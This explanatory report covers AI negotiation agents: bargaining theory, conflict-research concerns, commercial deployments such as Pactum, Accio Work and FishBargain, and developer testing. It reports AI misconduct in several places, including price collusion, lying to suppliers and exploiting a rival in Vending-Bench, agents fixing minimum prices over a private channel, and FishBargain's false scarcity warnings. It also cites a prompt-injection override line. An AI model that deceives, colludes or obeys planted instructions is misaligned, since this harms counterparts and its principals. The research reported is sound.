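# Commercial AI negotiation agents and the testing of bargaining behavior

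## Bargaining, AI agents that bargain, and why conflict researchers want it measured

An AI negotiation agent is an AI model that makes and responds to offers, and sometimes closes deals, for a person or company called its principal. The principal might be a retailer with thousands of small supply contracts to renew, or someone with a used bicycle to sell. When both sides use agents, the process is called agent-to-agent negotiation, and a deal can go through without any human reading the messages. Most recent agents run on large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. How they bargain depends partly on the principal's instructions and partly on tendencies the model picked up in training.

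A bargaining evaluation is a repeatable test of how a model negotiates and what results it gets. Such tests are useful to anyone who gives an agent a budget, and to conflict-reduction researchers, who try to prevent harmful bargaining failures, threats and escalation involving AI systems. Some of these researchers were already asking for such measurements in 2020. Both groups rely on the same few ideas from economics, which the example of a single sale is enough to introduce.

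### One sale

Suppose a seller will accept no less than 40 dollars for a bicycle, and a buyer will pay up to 100. These limits are their reservation values, the worst terms each would accept. The 60-dollar gap between them is the surplus, the total gain from the deal, which exists only if the sale happens. Any price from 40 to 100 dollars is a possible deal, and the price determines how they divide the surplus. At 70 dollars, each side gains 30. At 90, the seller gains 50 and the buyer 10, so the seller's surplus share is about 83 percent.

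If the talks end without a sale, the result is an impasse, and here the two sides miss out on 60 dollars of gain. Had the buyer's limit been 30, no price would have suited both, and walking away would have been the right outcome. An agent can also fail by agreeing to terms worse than its principal's limit. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The least capable group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2 percent of negotiations, while the most capable group did so in none. A high deal rate, the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement, therefore doesn't always mean that the agents bargained well.

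In the same experiment, the buyer's average share of the surplus varied with the model. When a model bargained against a copy of itself under a common set of instructions, the buyer received 40 percent with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen. The principal's choices mattered more than the model, since the level of patience set in each agent's instructions accounted for 90 percent of the variation in shares that the design produced.

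When price is the only issue, every extra dollar for the seller is a dollar less for the buyer. Splitting a fixed gain this way is called distributive bargaining. Suppose the parties also negotiate delivery, and bringing the bicycle today instead of next week is worth 20 to the buyer and costs the seller 5. With delivery next week and a price of 70, each gains 30. With delivery today and a price of 80, the buyer gains 40 (120 minus 80) and the seller gains 35 (80 minus 45). Both do better because the surplus has grown from 60 to 75. Trading across issues to increase the total gain is called integrative bargaining.

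To find that better deal, the seller has to learn that the buyer cares about the date. But a buyer who admits this also reveals that they might accept a higher price. Creating value and claiming it therefore conflict, so *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) scored them separately in a contest where 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents.

### Hard bargaining and exploitation

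Suppose the seller opens at $98, comes down a dollar at a time and refuses anything under $90. This is hard bargaining, which means making high demands and few concessions at the risk of impasse. It may or may not benefit the seller, but it doesn't require any false statements.

Another seller gets the same 90 dollars by inventing a rival bidder, or by promising delivery today without intending to deliver. This is exploitation, which means gaining through deception, manipulation, broken promises or a counterpart's weakness. AI agents have weaknesses that people lack. In their contest, Vaccaro and colleagues saw prompt injection, a tactic in which one party plants text in a message that the other party's model treats as an instruction. A human buyer would not obey a message that said "ignore your budget and accept".

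The price is 90 and the seller's share is 83 percent in both cases, so no figure computed from the final terms can distinguish the two sellers. Someone has to check what each seller told the buyer and whether it was true. Declining to reveal the limit of 40 is plainly acceptable. Claiming to be unable to go below 80 is a more awkward case, because the claim is false and therefore deceptive under the definition above, but many people would tolerate it in a street market.

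The skills needed to cooperate and to exploit also overlap. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that an agent whose interests partly conflict with another's has to learn to send messages that the other will take as honest, and to tell honest messages from false ones. A swindler needs both abilities too. Understanding a counterpart also helps an agent find both joint gains and weaknesses.

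### Why parties who would both gain may still fail to agree

Someone who knows both limits can see that the bicycle should be sold, but the buyer and seller each know only their own. A seller with a limit of 40 can get a better price by acting as if it were 60, and a buyer with a limit of 100 by acting as if it were 75. If both pretend too much, the sale falls through.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that under fairly general conditions, no bargaining procedure moves an object from seller to buyer in every case where the buyer values it more, and only in those cases, when both sides act in their own interest. The theorem assumes one seller, one buyer and one indivisible object. Each party knows their own valuation and treats the other's as a random draw, independent of their own, from a range in which every value has some chance of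 occurring. The two ranges overlap. Both parties are risk neutral, and the object's worth to them does not depend on how much money they have. Each can refuse to take part if they expect to lose by it, and no outsider adds money.

The proof covers every form of bargaining because of a result called the revelation principle. A mediator could reproduce the outcome of any bargaining game between two self-interested parties by asking both for their true valuations and then playing their strategies for them. The proof therefore only needs to consider procedures in which each party does best by reporting honestly. A seller who would accept as little as 40 could claim a minimum of 60, so the rules must leave the honest seller at least as well off as the lie would. The same applies to the buyer. The rewards needed to keep both parties honest add up to more than the deal is worth.

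Suppose each party's valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and both name a price at the same moment. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. Each party's strategy is the best response to the other's when the seller asks two thirds of their own valuation plus 25 and the buyer offers two thirds of theirs plus 8⅓. The bicycle seller, whose valuation is 40, asks about 52. A buyer with a limit of 100 offers 75, and they trade at about 63. A buyer with a limit of 60 offers only about 48, so there is no sale and a gain of 20 is lost.

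Under these strategies, trade takes place only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 25, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other rules yield a larger expected gain in this example. It follows that about 44 percent of worthwhile sales fail. These are the sales with the smallest gains, so only about 16 percent of the possible gain is lost. To make every worthwhile sale happen, an outsider would have to contribute at least 16.7 per negotiation on average, which equals the entire expected gain from trade.

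The result depends on its conditions. If everyone knows that sellers of such bicycles never need more than 50 and buyers always value them at 80 or above, a fixed price of 65 works every time. Myerson and Satterthwaite give another exception: when the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, the rule "sell at 2 if both agree" is efficient. *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, by Garratt and Pycia, shows that two privately informed parties can also trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough, or if their wealth affects their valuations strongly enough.

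Where the theorem does apply, greater skill cannot prevent every impasse, so an impasse between two AI agents does not show that either bargained badly. Real agents can also do worse than the theoretical best. In Liang and Xu's experiment, where the buyer knew the demand for the product and the seller did not, the agents reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25. When the experimenters put a cost on waiting, the delay used up 21 to 34 percent of the best achievable surplus.

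Talks can also fail when nothing is hidden. For example, a seller might program an agent so that it cannot sell below 80, while the buyer programs one so that it cannot pay more than 60. Each limit is sensible by itself, but together they rule out every price. If only the seller had set a limit, the buyer would have paid 80 and still come out 20 ahead.

Game theorists model this as Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda on preventing conflict between very powerful AI systems, gives each driver 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. With these payoffs, going straight is the better choice for a driver who thinks the other has less than a one in ten chance of going straight.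 If both drivers believe this, they will both go straight and crash, even though each chose correctly given that belief.

In Chicken, a driver also gains an advantage by being the first to throw the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. Clifton worries about "commitment races" of this kind between AI systems, or between the people in charge of them. One remedy in the agenda is to commit to carrying out the threat only if the other side turns down a particular reasonable split. Clifton admits that this is brittle, since two parties with different ideas of a reasonable split would face the same problem again.

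### What conflict researchers fear

The arithmetic from the bicycle example also applies to war. Clifton's agenda includes a model of two countries that dispute a territory. Suppose the territory is worth 100, each country has an even chance of winning, and fighting would cost each 20. War is then worth 30 to each country on average (half of 100, minus 20). Any division that gives both at least 30 beats fighting, so each country's reservation value is 30, and the surplus is 40, the combined cost of the war. If the countries cannot divide the territory, they could use a trusted simulation of the war to decide who gets it and still save the 40.

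Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* gives three main reasons why rational agents might fight. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and reasons not to disclose it. They may be unable to bind themselves to a peaceful settlement, as when a rising power cannot credibly promise restraint later. Or they may make incompatible commitments. Advanced AI systems might handle some of these problems better than people do, for instance by letting a counterpart inspect a copy of their code. Clifton is wary of counting on this, partly because AI systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can do such inspections, and partly because being able to make more credible commitments also lets them make more credible threats.

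The 2020 agenda concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The losses from failed bargaining could grow with the power of the bargainers. The agenda discusses extortion at length, as well as war. In one example, a target that gives in to a threat loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. When a buyer walks away from a bicycle sale, the seller loses only the deal, but extortion can leave the target worse off than if the two had never met, and carrying out the threat leaves both worse off.

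The Center on Long-Term Risk, the British charity that published the agenda, tries to reduce the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale from advanced AI, and it sees conflict between AI systems as a possible cause. These researchers therefore want to measure more than prices and deal rates. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, written for the same charity, lists tendencies to make large threats, escalate and punish disproportionately, along with spite (a preference for frustrating others) and an appetite for risk. It also covers whether models can find mutually beneficial solutions and coordinate on them, and whether training a model to resist exploitation makes it more punitive. That last question might also matter to companies trying to make their shopping agents harder to swindle.

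Dafoe and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, approached bargaining from machine learning. They wanted training environments in which cooperative skill is necessary, learnable and measurable, and they suggested test environments for agents' "coercive disposition". Machine learning had mostly practiced on games of pure conflict, such as chess, Go and two-player poker, in which there is no joint gain. In a rough count of citations, they found that 10 to 15 percent of the multi-agent work cited by machine learning and reinforcement learning papers dealt with pure conflict, compared with 2 percent for economics papers.

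The interest has lasted, though its focus has narrowed. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* listed the behavior of models in long interactions with one another as a candidate topic, and the charity expected its work on current models to make collaboration with leading AI labs possible. By late 2026, according to its *Research* page, much of its bargaining work concerned "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to agents' bargaining strategies that leave every party better off whatever strategies they began with. As part of that work, it plans to test models for behavior and reasoning that would hinder such changes.

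### From negotiating agents to less conflict

Conflict researchers can ask developers to test how their models bargain, but commercial demand might give developers their own reasons to do so. The hope is that users will want agents that negotiate, so developers will measure bargaining, the measurements will shape the models, and the models will cause less conflict. Any of these steps could fail even if the others succeed.

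Demand for AI agents that bargain might be low, or people might want agents for something else. A person who asks an agent for the cheapest flight wants it to search, and the airline has nobody to bargain with.

Demand might also be strong without leading developers to measure bargaining behavior. A firm that sells a negotiation product can build it on another company's model and keep its test results private, so the model's developer learns little. Or a developer might test bargaining out of scientific curiosity, or for safety reasons unrelated to customers. Those tests would help conflict researchers, but growing demand would be no reason to expect more of them.

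A bargaining test may change nothing if the developer runs it once for a publication and trains the next model without it. It may also reward dishonesty. If the score counts only an agent's share of the surplus, it rewards a seller who invents a rival bidder as much as one who patiently holds out. Clifton notes that ranking agents and selecting those that do best relative to their opponents resembles the evolutionary pressure that may have produced spite, because an agent can rise in the ranking by giving up some of its own gains to inflict larger losses on a rival.

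Finally, models might become better at bargaining without making conflict any less likely. Models that behave well when bargaining over bicycles may not do so in disputes where one side can seriously harm the other. Agents that cooperate well can also collude at the expense of others, for example when competitors coordinate to keep prices high. Dafoe and colleagues discuss this danger but still conjecture that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill are good on balance, partly because improvements in coercion tend to cancel out when everyone has them, while improvements in cooperation add up. They say this holds best for coercion that merely moves wealth from one party to another. For destructive coercion, which conflict researchers fear most, their argument relies on deterrence and the example of nuclear weapons.

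## Where businesses and consumers want agents that negotiate

A large company can have thousands of suppliers whose contracts are too small for its purchasing staff to spend time on. Pactum, a startup founded around 2019, sells AI agents that negotiate these contracts, and Walmart was one of its early customers. Kahn (2021), in *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions*, describes how the software worked in its first years. Pactum's staff asked the customer what it wanted on price, delivery, payment dates and quality guarantees, which of these it would trade for others, and what it would never accept. A chatbot then asked each supplier about its priorities and looked for the terms that were best for the customer and still satisfactory to the supplier. For example, a supplier short of cash might give a discount in return for earlier payment.

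The agent represents only Walmart in the negotiation, and a person at the supplier types replies to it. In 2023, Walmart used it with suppliers of equipment for its own operations, not with suppliers of the goods on its shelves, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. Its use has since spread. In *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, Revilla and Saenz (2025) give Walmart as an example of full autonomy, in which AI settles replenishment terms for low-margin items that the company buys often and no human approves the deal. Procurement Magazine (2026) reports that Pactum negotiates price discounts and payment terms for Walmart, including how long Walmart has to pay.

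Nearly all the published results come from Pactum itself. In 2021 its co-founder Martin Rand told Kahn that a large customer like Walmart gained 2.8 to 6.8 percent in profitability from each deal. In 2023 Pactum said Walmart saved an average of 3 percent in a campaign of simultaneous negotiations with 2,000 suppliers. Pactum's *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous* now reports typical cost reductions of 1 to 7 percent, and more than 50 corporate customers with $55 billion of spending. None of these figures comes with a comparison to what a human buyer would have got, or to what Walmart would have saved by emailing every supplier to ask for 3 percent off. But if nobody would otherwise have reopened a contract, its old terms may be the right comparison.

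Suppliers seem to tolerate the chatbot fairly well. About 75 percent preferred it to a human in results reported by Fox Business, and Pactum reports 82 percent for a Walmart campaign on payment terms. Such surveys may leave out suppliers who ignored the chatbot. Still, many of these firms had never received much attention from a human buyer, and Rand said that some felt more "heard" by the software.

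Pactum's 2021 price list had two options, both with an annual fee of $120,000. The first added a quarter of the first year's gains, minus the annual fee, so a customer that gained a million dollars would have paid $250,000 in total for the year. The second added $600 to $6,500 for each successful negotiation. The first option rewarded Pactum for getting better terms, while the second rewarded it for reaching agreement on any terms the customer allowed.

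Other companies give their agents less authority. Revilla and Saenz report that the shipping company Maersk has AI negotiate freight services but leaves final approval to a human expert. The telecom companies Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom have used similar systems for maintenance and operations contracts. At a multinational utility, the legal software Luminance flags contracts due for renewal and drafts new ones, but doesn't send them. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone were running AI negotiators at scale by July 2026, with binding contracts. Liang and Xu report that other large buyers, including Boeing and BP, also use such systems.

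Companies can also get good terms from suppliers by running auctions. Maersk already ran electronic auctions when it began looking at Pactum, and its head of digital procurement, Jacob Gorm Larsen, wanted to find out when negotiation would do better. He told Kahn that an auction on price alone reveals little about what each side would give up for faster delivery or different payment dates. A company may have little use for a negotiation agent when only price matters and several suppliers compete.

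Forecasts of AI use in purchasing far exceed the recorded use so far. Revilla and Saenz cite a prediction by the research firm Gartner that half of all companies will use AI tools to help negotiate supplier contracts by 2027. *Agentic Procurement*, by the investment firm Activant Capital, cites another prediction, that AI agents will act as intermediaries in $15 trillion of business purchases by 2028. That sum is a poor guide to the demand for bargaining because it would include purchases that involve none, such as an agent's reorder of printer paper at the catalog price. More usefully, Activant Capital argues that software will buy from software in corporate purchasing before it does in consumer shopping.

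### Small importers and secondhand sellers

Small businesses can get a similar service from Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that also develops the Qwen models. Its marketplace Alibaba.com connects businesses with manufacturers and wholesalers, and its agent platform Accio Work can find suppliers there and haggle with them on the buyer's behalf. In the latest version, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026), the user enters a target price, a delivery time and specifications, and the agent then contacts several suppliers at once and bargains over price, sample costs, production times, minimum order sizes and shipping. It can use the best terms from one supplier as a reference point in talks with the others, so it has no need to invent a rival offer.

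Messages go through the marketplace's ordinary messaging system, so the supplier may answer in person or use software to reply. Alibaba.com is promoting the use of software. In *From B2B to A2A* (2026), a press release for a pitch competition, it announced that global trade was shifting to "agent-to-agent" commerce. For now, Accio's user must approve the price, terms, order and payment. Alibaba counts more than 10 million monthly users of Accio Work, but that number includes people who use it for other business tasks, and it doesn't show whether the agent gets better prices than users would get on their own.

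Alibaba also owns Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for secondhand goods, where haggling is routine and sellers are often away when a buyer writes. *FishBargain* (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Alibaba employees, describes an agent that answers for the seller. It bargains with human buyers, mostly over price, and thousands of sellers have tried it. One part of the agent works out what the buyer is offering, even from a request such as "20 percent off". Another considers how the buyer might react and chooses the next move, such as a counteroffer or a refusal. The agent then draws a price from a permitted range and writes a message.

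To vary the messages, the system picks a persuasive technique at random. It may praise the item's quality, use humor, add a gift, promise good after-sales service, or warn that the item could sell out soon. Kong and colleagues describe no check on whether another buyer is interested or whether the seller will provide the service. The warning about selling out can therefore be false, and an agent that uses a false warning to get a higher price has exploited the buyer, even if nobody designed it to lie.

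Kong and colleagues compared FishBargain with a baseline agent that lacked these parts. FishBargain reached a deal in 69.3 percent of conversations, compared with 55.3 percent for the baseline. Its prices were also higher, at 15.4 percent of the way from the seller's minimum to the asking price, compared with 4.8 percent. For an item listed at $100 with a minimum of $60, that means selling at about $66 instead of about $62. (Kong and colleagues describe a higher percentage as a gain for the buyer, but under their formula it is a gain for the seller.) They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge from the conversations whether there was a deal and at what price, so these results are not records of completed payments.

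Most of the improvement came from tracking the buyer's price rather than from bargaining tactics. When the researchers gave the baseline agent only the part that tracks the price, it reached a deal in 68.2 percent of conversations, almost as many as the full system. With only the persuasive techniques, it reached a deal in 59.6 percent. The baseline agent's main weakness seems to have been losing track of the numbers.

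It's hard to tell how many Xianyu sellers want such an agent. The platform's president told Fan (2025, *Alibaba's secondhand goods platform employs AI*) that 45 million customers use its AI applications, but these include search and price information. Some sellers use open-source bot software for Xianyu instead of relying on Alibaba. DEV.co reviewed that software, found no visible filter on incoming messages, and warned that it may be vulnerable to prompt injection.

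### Buying at the posted price

Large retailers are now preparing for simpler shopping agents that find a product, put it in a cart and pay the listed price. In October 2026 Walmart announced a gateway for such agents, promising "transparency, security, control and convenience" in *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026). Customers will be able to track orders, set spending limits and revoke an agent's access, according to Radar Digital's *Walmart announces Agent Gateway for shopping with AI* (2026). Walmart's own agents, by contrast, negotiate with its suppliers. Shopping agents also need the retailer's permission to shop, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026).

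The technical standards for agent shopping also show what their designers expect agents to do. OpenAI, Meta and the payments company Stripe created the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a common format for purchases by AI agents. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* lists parts that let an agent browse a catalog, fill a cart, check out and pass on payment details securely. xpay's *ACP — Agentic Commerce Protocol* adds that the April 2026 version handles shipping options, discounts and promotions. Promotions let the seller lower the price, but none of these parts lets the buyer's agent offer less than the listed price or the seller answer with a counteroffer.

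The protocol includes "capability negotiation", according to the payments company Eco. In software, this usually means that two programs establish which features they both support, not that they negotiate a price. Other protocols, including Google's AP2 and UCP, may treat offers differently. A checkout format doesn't prevent haggling, because two agents could agree on a price in ordinary messages and then use the protocol to pay, if the merchant is willing to bargain.

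Even simple purchases have had a slow start. OpenAI launched the protocol with Instant Checkout, a feature for buying products inside ChatGPT, and retired the feature in March 2026. According to Eco, only about a dozen merchants on the e-commerce platform Shopify used it. That shows little interest from merchants, who have to do the technical work, but it's weaker evidence about what shoppers want.

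### The economic case for more haggling

Most shops post prices partly because haggling takes time, and the saving on a cheap item isn't worth it. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents could change this by cutting transaction costs, the effort of finding a trading partner, agreeing on terms and checking that the other side keeps to them. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who explained the existence of firms by the cost of using markets. An agent can ask many sellers for quotes at once and keep going after a person would have given up, so people might attempt deals that previously weren't worth the trouble.

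Agents might also bargain differently. In standard models, people settle because delay leaves them worse off. An agent is limited more by computing power than by time, so it can start early and hold many negotiations at once. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts bargaining in January 2026 over a rental for summer 2027. They expect agents to be adopted first where people already pay someone to act for them, as in real estate and job search. Someone who buys a house once a decade faces professionals who handle sales every week, and an agent that draws on millions of past transactions could reduce that disadvantage.

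Easier negotiation has drawbacks too. AI has made it so easy to apply for jobs that some employers now struggle to pick out good candidates, and a seller who receives 300 opening bids for one bicycle would have a similar problem. Sellers might also make their prices more confusing in response to better-informed buyers. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether people would be better off overall. Much of their paper is prediction, and they acknowledge that the consumer agent they have in mind "does not yet exist, at least in the form being imagined".

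How much agents negotiate will depend partly on who controls them. Shahidi and colleagues contrast an agent that users bring to every shop with a "bowling-shoe" agent, which the platform lends to visitors. The borrowed agent may work more smoothly, but it could steer users toward whatever suits the platform. The platform also has little reason to let it bargain hard on the user's behalf.

Researchers at Microsoft similarly worry about "walled gardens", where an airline's customers, for example, can only talk to the airline's own agent. In *Opening digital markets so AI can shop — and negotiate — for you*, they argue for an open market in which any person's assistant agent can deal with any company's service agent. David Rothschild, one of the researchers, expects the few platforms that already hold most people's attention to do everything they can to keep those people from leaving. He and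 his colleagues argue that in an open market, customers could switch more easily and companies would compete by improving their products instead of buying attention.

This open market would need standard ways for agents to find each other, communicate without a script and transact securely. Rothschild accepts that agents may also have to work under tight constraints for safety. An assistant in this market could negotiate an apartment lease with an unfamiliar agent from a company that has a strong incentive to take advantage of it. Bargaining tests would be more useful there than in a shop that posts its prices. But the proposal describes a market that Microsoft's researchers would like to see and isn't evidence that customers are asking for one.

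### Why someone selling an agent would need a test

Suppose an agent buys the bicycle from the earlier example for $90. Its principal would have paid $100 and sees a saving of $10. The seller would have accepted $40, but the principal never finds that out. If the agent fails to reach a deal, the principal can't tell whether both sides would have accepted any price. In a test, the designers set both sides' limits, so they know how much surplus was available and how much of it the agent captured.

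The company that sells the agent is in almost the same position as its customers. FishBargain's developers didn't know the most each buyer would have paid, so they couldn't calculate a surplus share. They measured prices against the seller's minimum instead.

General rankings of models are also a poor guide for a business choosing an agent to negotiate. Liang and Xu set the most capable OpenAI, Google and Alibaba models in their study against one another. Changing which company's model played the seller shifted the division of the surplus by 7 to 18 percentage points, or $7,000 to $18,000 on a contract with a surplus of $100,000. Alibaba's best Qwen model was highly capable by other measures, but as a seller it kept only 27 percent of the surplus against the OpenAI and Google models.

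Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect substantial demand for reliable information about how agents perform. They think some of it will come from word of mouth and some from benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. They also expect users to worry, rightly, that companies will tune their agents to the tests.

Large buyers may not need a public test, however. Walmart could randomly assign 2,000 suppliers to two competing agents and compare the terms each agent negotiated. It would learn which agent got it better terms without knowing the worst terms any supplier would accept, and it could keep the result private. A person who sells one bicycle a year can't run that comparison. They may not ask for a public test either, because the loss from a weaker agent is hard to see. In Project Deal, an experimental marketplace run by the AI company Anthropic, people whose weaker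 agents got them worse deals did not notice. Demand for a public test might instead come from companies that sell good agents, which could use it to prove a difference their customers can't see.

### Perhaps people mainly want convenience

People may use agents mostly to save effort. Shahidi and colleagues expect some users to want better decisions, and others to accept equally good or even worse ones in return for much less work. Alibaba.com's president, Kuo Zhang, promotes Accio as a way to reduce work. "AI just handles the repetitive coordination that used to take over the evening," he wrote in a post quoted by Digital Commerce 360. Some of Pactum's products also automate paperwork more than bargaining. Pactum reports that its software cut the time for processing purchase requests at the utility company SUEZ by 90 percent and removed 80 percent of manual reviews.

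Users who want convenience need to know that an agent will order the right item, stay within the budget and notice a fraudulent invoice. *AI agents can talk, but can they actually do the work?* (Zhang, 2026) describes CommerceAgentBench, a test of this kind that Alibaba.com built from 107 tasks taken from real online trade, such as comparing suppliers, publishing product listings, planning shipments and handling returns. The test grades the outcome, for example whether a listing went live with the correct details. The best model completed 61.7 percent of the tasks. Agents had trouble spotting a suspicious payment in a long email thread, working out the full cost of imported goods and settling disputes in which the documents disagreed.

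Alibaba.com sells an agent that haggles, but Zhang mentions no score for how good a price an agent obtained. Completing tasks is probably a more urgent problem than getting better prices, since nearly four in ten tasks went wrong. FishBargain's results fit this view, because most of its gains came from reading the buyer's offer correctly.

Reliability tests can catch some bargaining failures, such as accepting a price beyond the principal's limit. But if a buyer's limit is $100, purchases at $41 and $99 both pass, as does one the agent secured by lying. Customers who gave Pactum a quarter of their gains were clearly paying for better terms as well as saved time. So there is demand for bargaining, but the best evidence comes from corporate purchasing and secondhand sales. In ordinary retail, companies have so far mostly built checkout tools.

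The reliability problem may also limit what agents negotiate about. Zhang advises businesses to let agents handle supplier comparisons and routine listings, and to keep a person involved in complicated negotiations. If businesses follow that advice, agents will mostly negotiate small, repetitive contracts, where failing to reach a deal does little harm.

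## What AI developers have tested and the reasons they gave

### Before there was a market

AI laboratories were teaching models to bargain long before they expected to sell negotiation agents. In 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook, now Meta, published *Deal or No Deal?*, for which they collected 5,808 conversations between people dividing a few books, hats and balls. Each person had a private list of what the items were worth. Models trained on these conversations learned to haggle in English, and some learned to feign interest in a worthless item so they could later concede it. Facebook presented the work as a step toward a personal digital assistant, but it released the code for free and had no negotiation service to sell.

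Meta and DeepMind moved on to Diplomacy, a board game in which players make alliances in private and often break them. Meta's Cicero (2022) negotiated with people in online games and ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than once. The same year, János Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind studied agents that broke their agreements in Diplomacy, and tested whether other agents could discourage this by punishing the offenders. University groups began testing how chatbots haggle in 2023.

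No customer was waiting for any of this, so a developer testing bargaining today doesn't by itself show that commercial demand is the reason. It matters which team ran the test, what the team wanted to find out, and whether anyone repeated it on the next model.

### Anthropic's experiments

Many of the recent tests come from Anthropic, where several teams have studied agents that trade. In 2025, the company let Claude run a small shop in its office in an experiment called Project Vend. Anthropic described such a shop as a good preliminary test of whether AI can manage and acquire economic resources. Success would suggest new ways for businesses to grow but also raise questions about lost jobs.

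Project Vend grew out of Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the startup Andon Labs designed the simulation partly for safety reasons, because in many scenarios where AI becomes dangerous, it first has to acquire money.

Anthropic ran Project Deal, the marketplace in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings, in December 2025. *Project Deal* (2026) says the experiment was meant to find out how close the world was to markets with agents on both sides, and whether people with stronger models would come out ahead. It describes the trading of people's real belongings as one of its main contributions, since economists had mostly studied such negotiations with imaginary goods. It also warns that the law and policy for such agents don't exist yet. Anthropic's *Economic Research* page lists the experiment alongside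 studies of jobs and of how people use Claude.

One survey question, closer to market research, asked participants if they would pay for an agent like this, and 46 percent said yes. But the participants were volunteers from an AI company who had each received $100 to spend, so their answers are weak evidence about ordinary customers. Anthropic announced no product with the results.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous behavior in advanced models, set out in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) to show how small quirks in individual agents can add up to the failure of a whole system, and to start a discussion about preventing it. In one experiment, three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same amount, and each tried to maximize its own profit. When the team gave them a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices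 by the third round. The team presented this as a danger rather than a skill that customers might want.

### Where the results appear in system cards

A system card is the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities and safety tests at release. Repeating a test across system cards lets the developer see whether each new model does better or worse than the last. At Anthropic, Vending-Bench came closest to being repeated in this way.

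Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) covers Vending-Bench 2 in two chapters. The chapter on capabilities gives the model's final bank balance. To do well on the test, a model must negotiate with suppliers by email, manage stock, set prices and stay on course for a simulated year. The chapter on alignment, or whether the model behaves as its developer intends, reports that Andon Labs saw Opus 4.6 collude on prices, lie to suppliers about exclusivity and take advantage of a rival's desperate situation during the same test.

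Anthropic had intended the test mainly to measure capability, so the evidence of dishonesty was incidental. Andon Labs then let Anthropic see the transcripts briefly, on condition that it use them only to diagnose the misbehavior. Anthropic pointed out that the simulation's instructions tell the model it will be judged "solely" on its bank balance. It advised other developers to be more careful about giving Opus 4.6 such instructions than they had been with earlier models.

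Anthropic still released the model. According to the card's abstract, the increases in misbehavior that the company found in specific areas never reached a level that affected its deployment assessment.

Andon Labs' testing appears again in the alignment assessment of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 again covered the simulation under both capabilities and alignment. It also describes the clearest case of a developer changing how it trained a model for business. Anthropic had trained the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, and found that this training had contributed to dishonesty. It left the training out of Opus 4.8.

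Andon Labs found no clear cases of the earlier misconduct in Opus 4.8, but the new model fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals. Anthropic wrote that it was working on training that would improve business ability while keeping the model ethical. It did not say whether the Vending-Bench simulation or some other check had exposed the problem with the old training.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published twelve days after the Opus 4.8 card, also reports a Vending-Bench result. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published the same day, described Fable 5 as a step back toward the earlier, more deceptive models. Anthropic released Fable 5 despite the bad result. The simulations may have influenced Anthropic's training and its warnings to developers, but there is no sign that they delayed a release.

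After June, the cards' tables of contents no longer list the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, have no section on Vending-Bench or on testing by Andon Labs. Both still have sections on office and legal work.

Anthropic doesn't explain the change in the summaries of these cards. It sometimes retires a test because its models have nearly reached the top score, as it did with a prompt injection benchmark it had used for several releases. That explanation fits less well here because a bank balance has no obvious maximum. Andon Labs can also keep running its simulation on Claude models even if Anthropic leaves the results out of its cards. Still, it would be odd for Anthropic to drop this test if customers were pressing it for proof that Claude bargains well.

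### What other developers have published

In November 2025, Microsoft researchers released *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market where agents for customers look for restaurants and home repairs, and agents for businesses answer them. The researchers wanted to study consumer welfare, fairness and resistance to manipulation, which they thought no one could safely test in a live market. The team, which included an economist, mainly measured how much customers gained from their purchases.

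The models in the experiments came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba. Microsoft could therefore publish their weaknesses but couldn't retrain them, and it had no model release of its own for which to repeat the test. The work is loosely connected to Microsoft's business, because the company offers the software on Azure AI Foundry Labs, which shows experimental work to developers who build on its cloud, as well as on GitHub. A company building a shopping agent on Azure could use the software to test the agent first.

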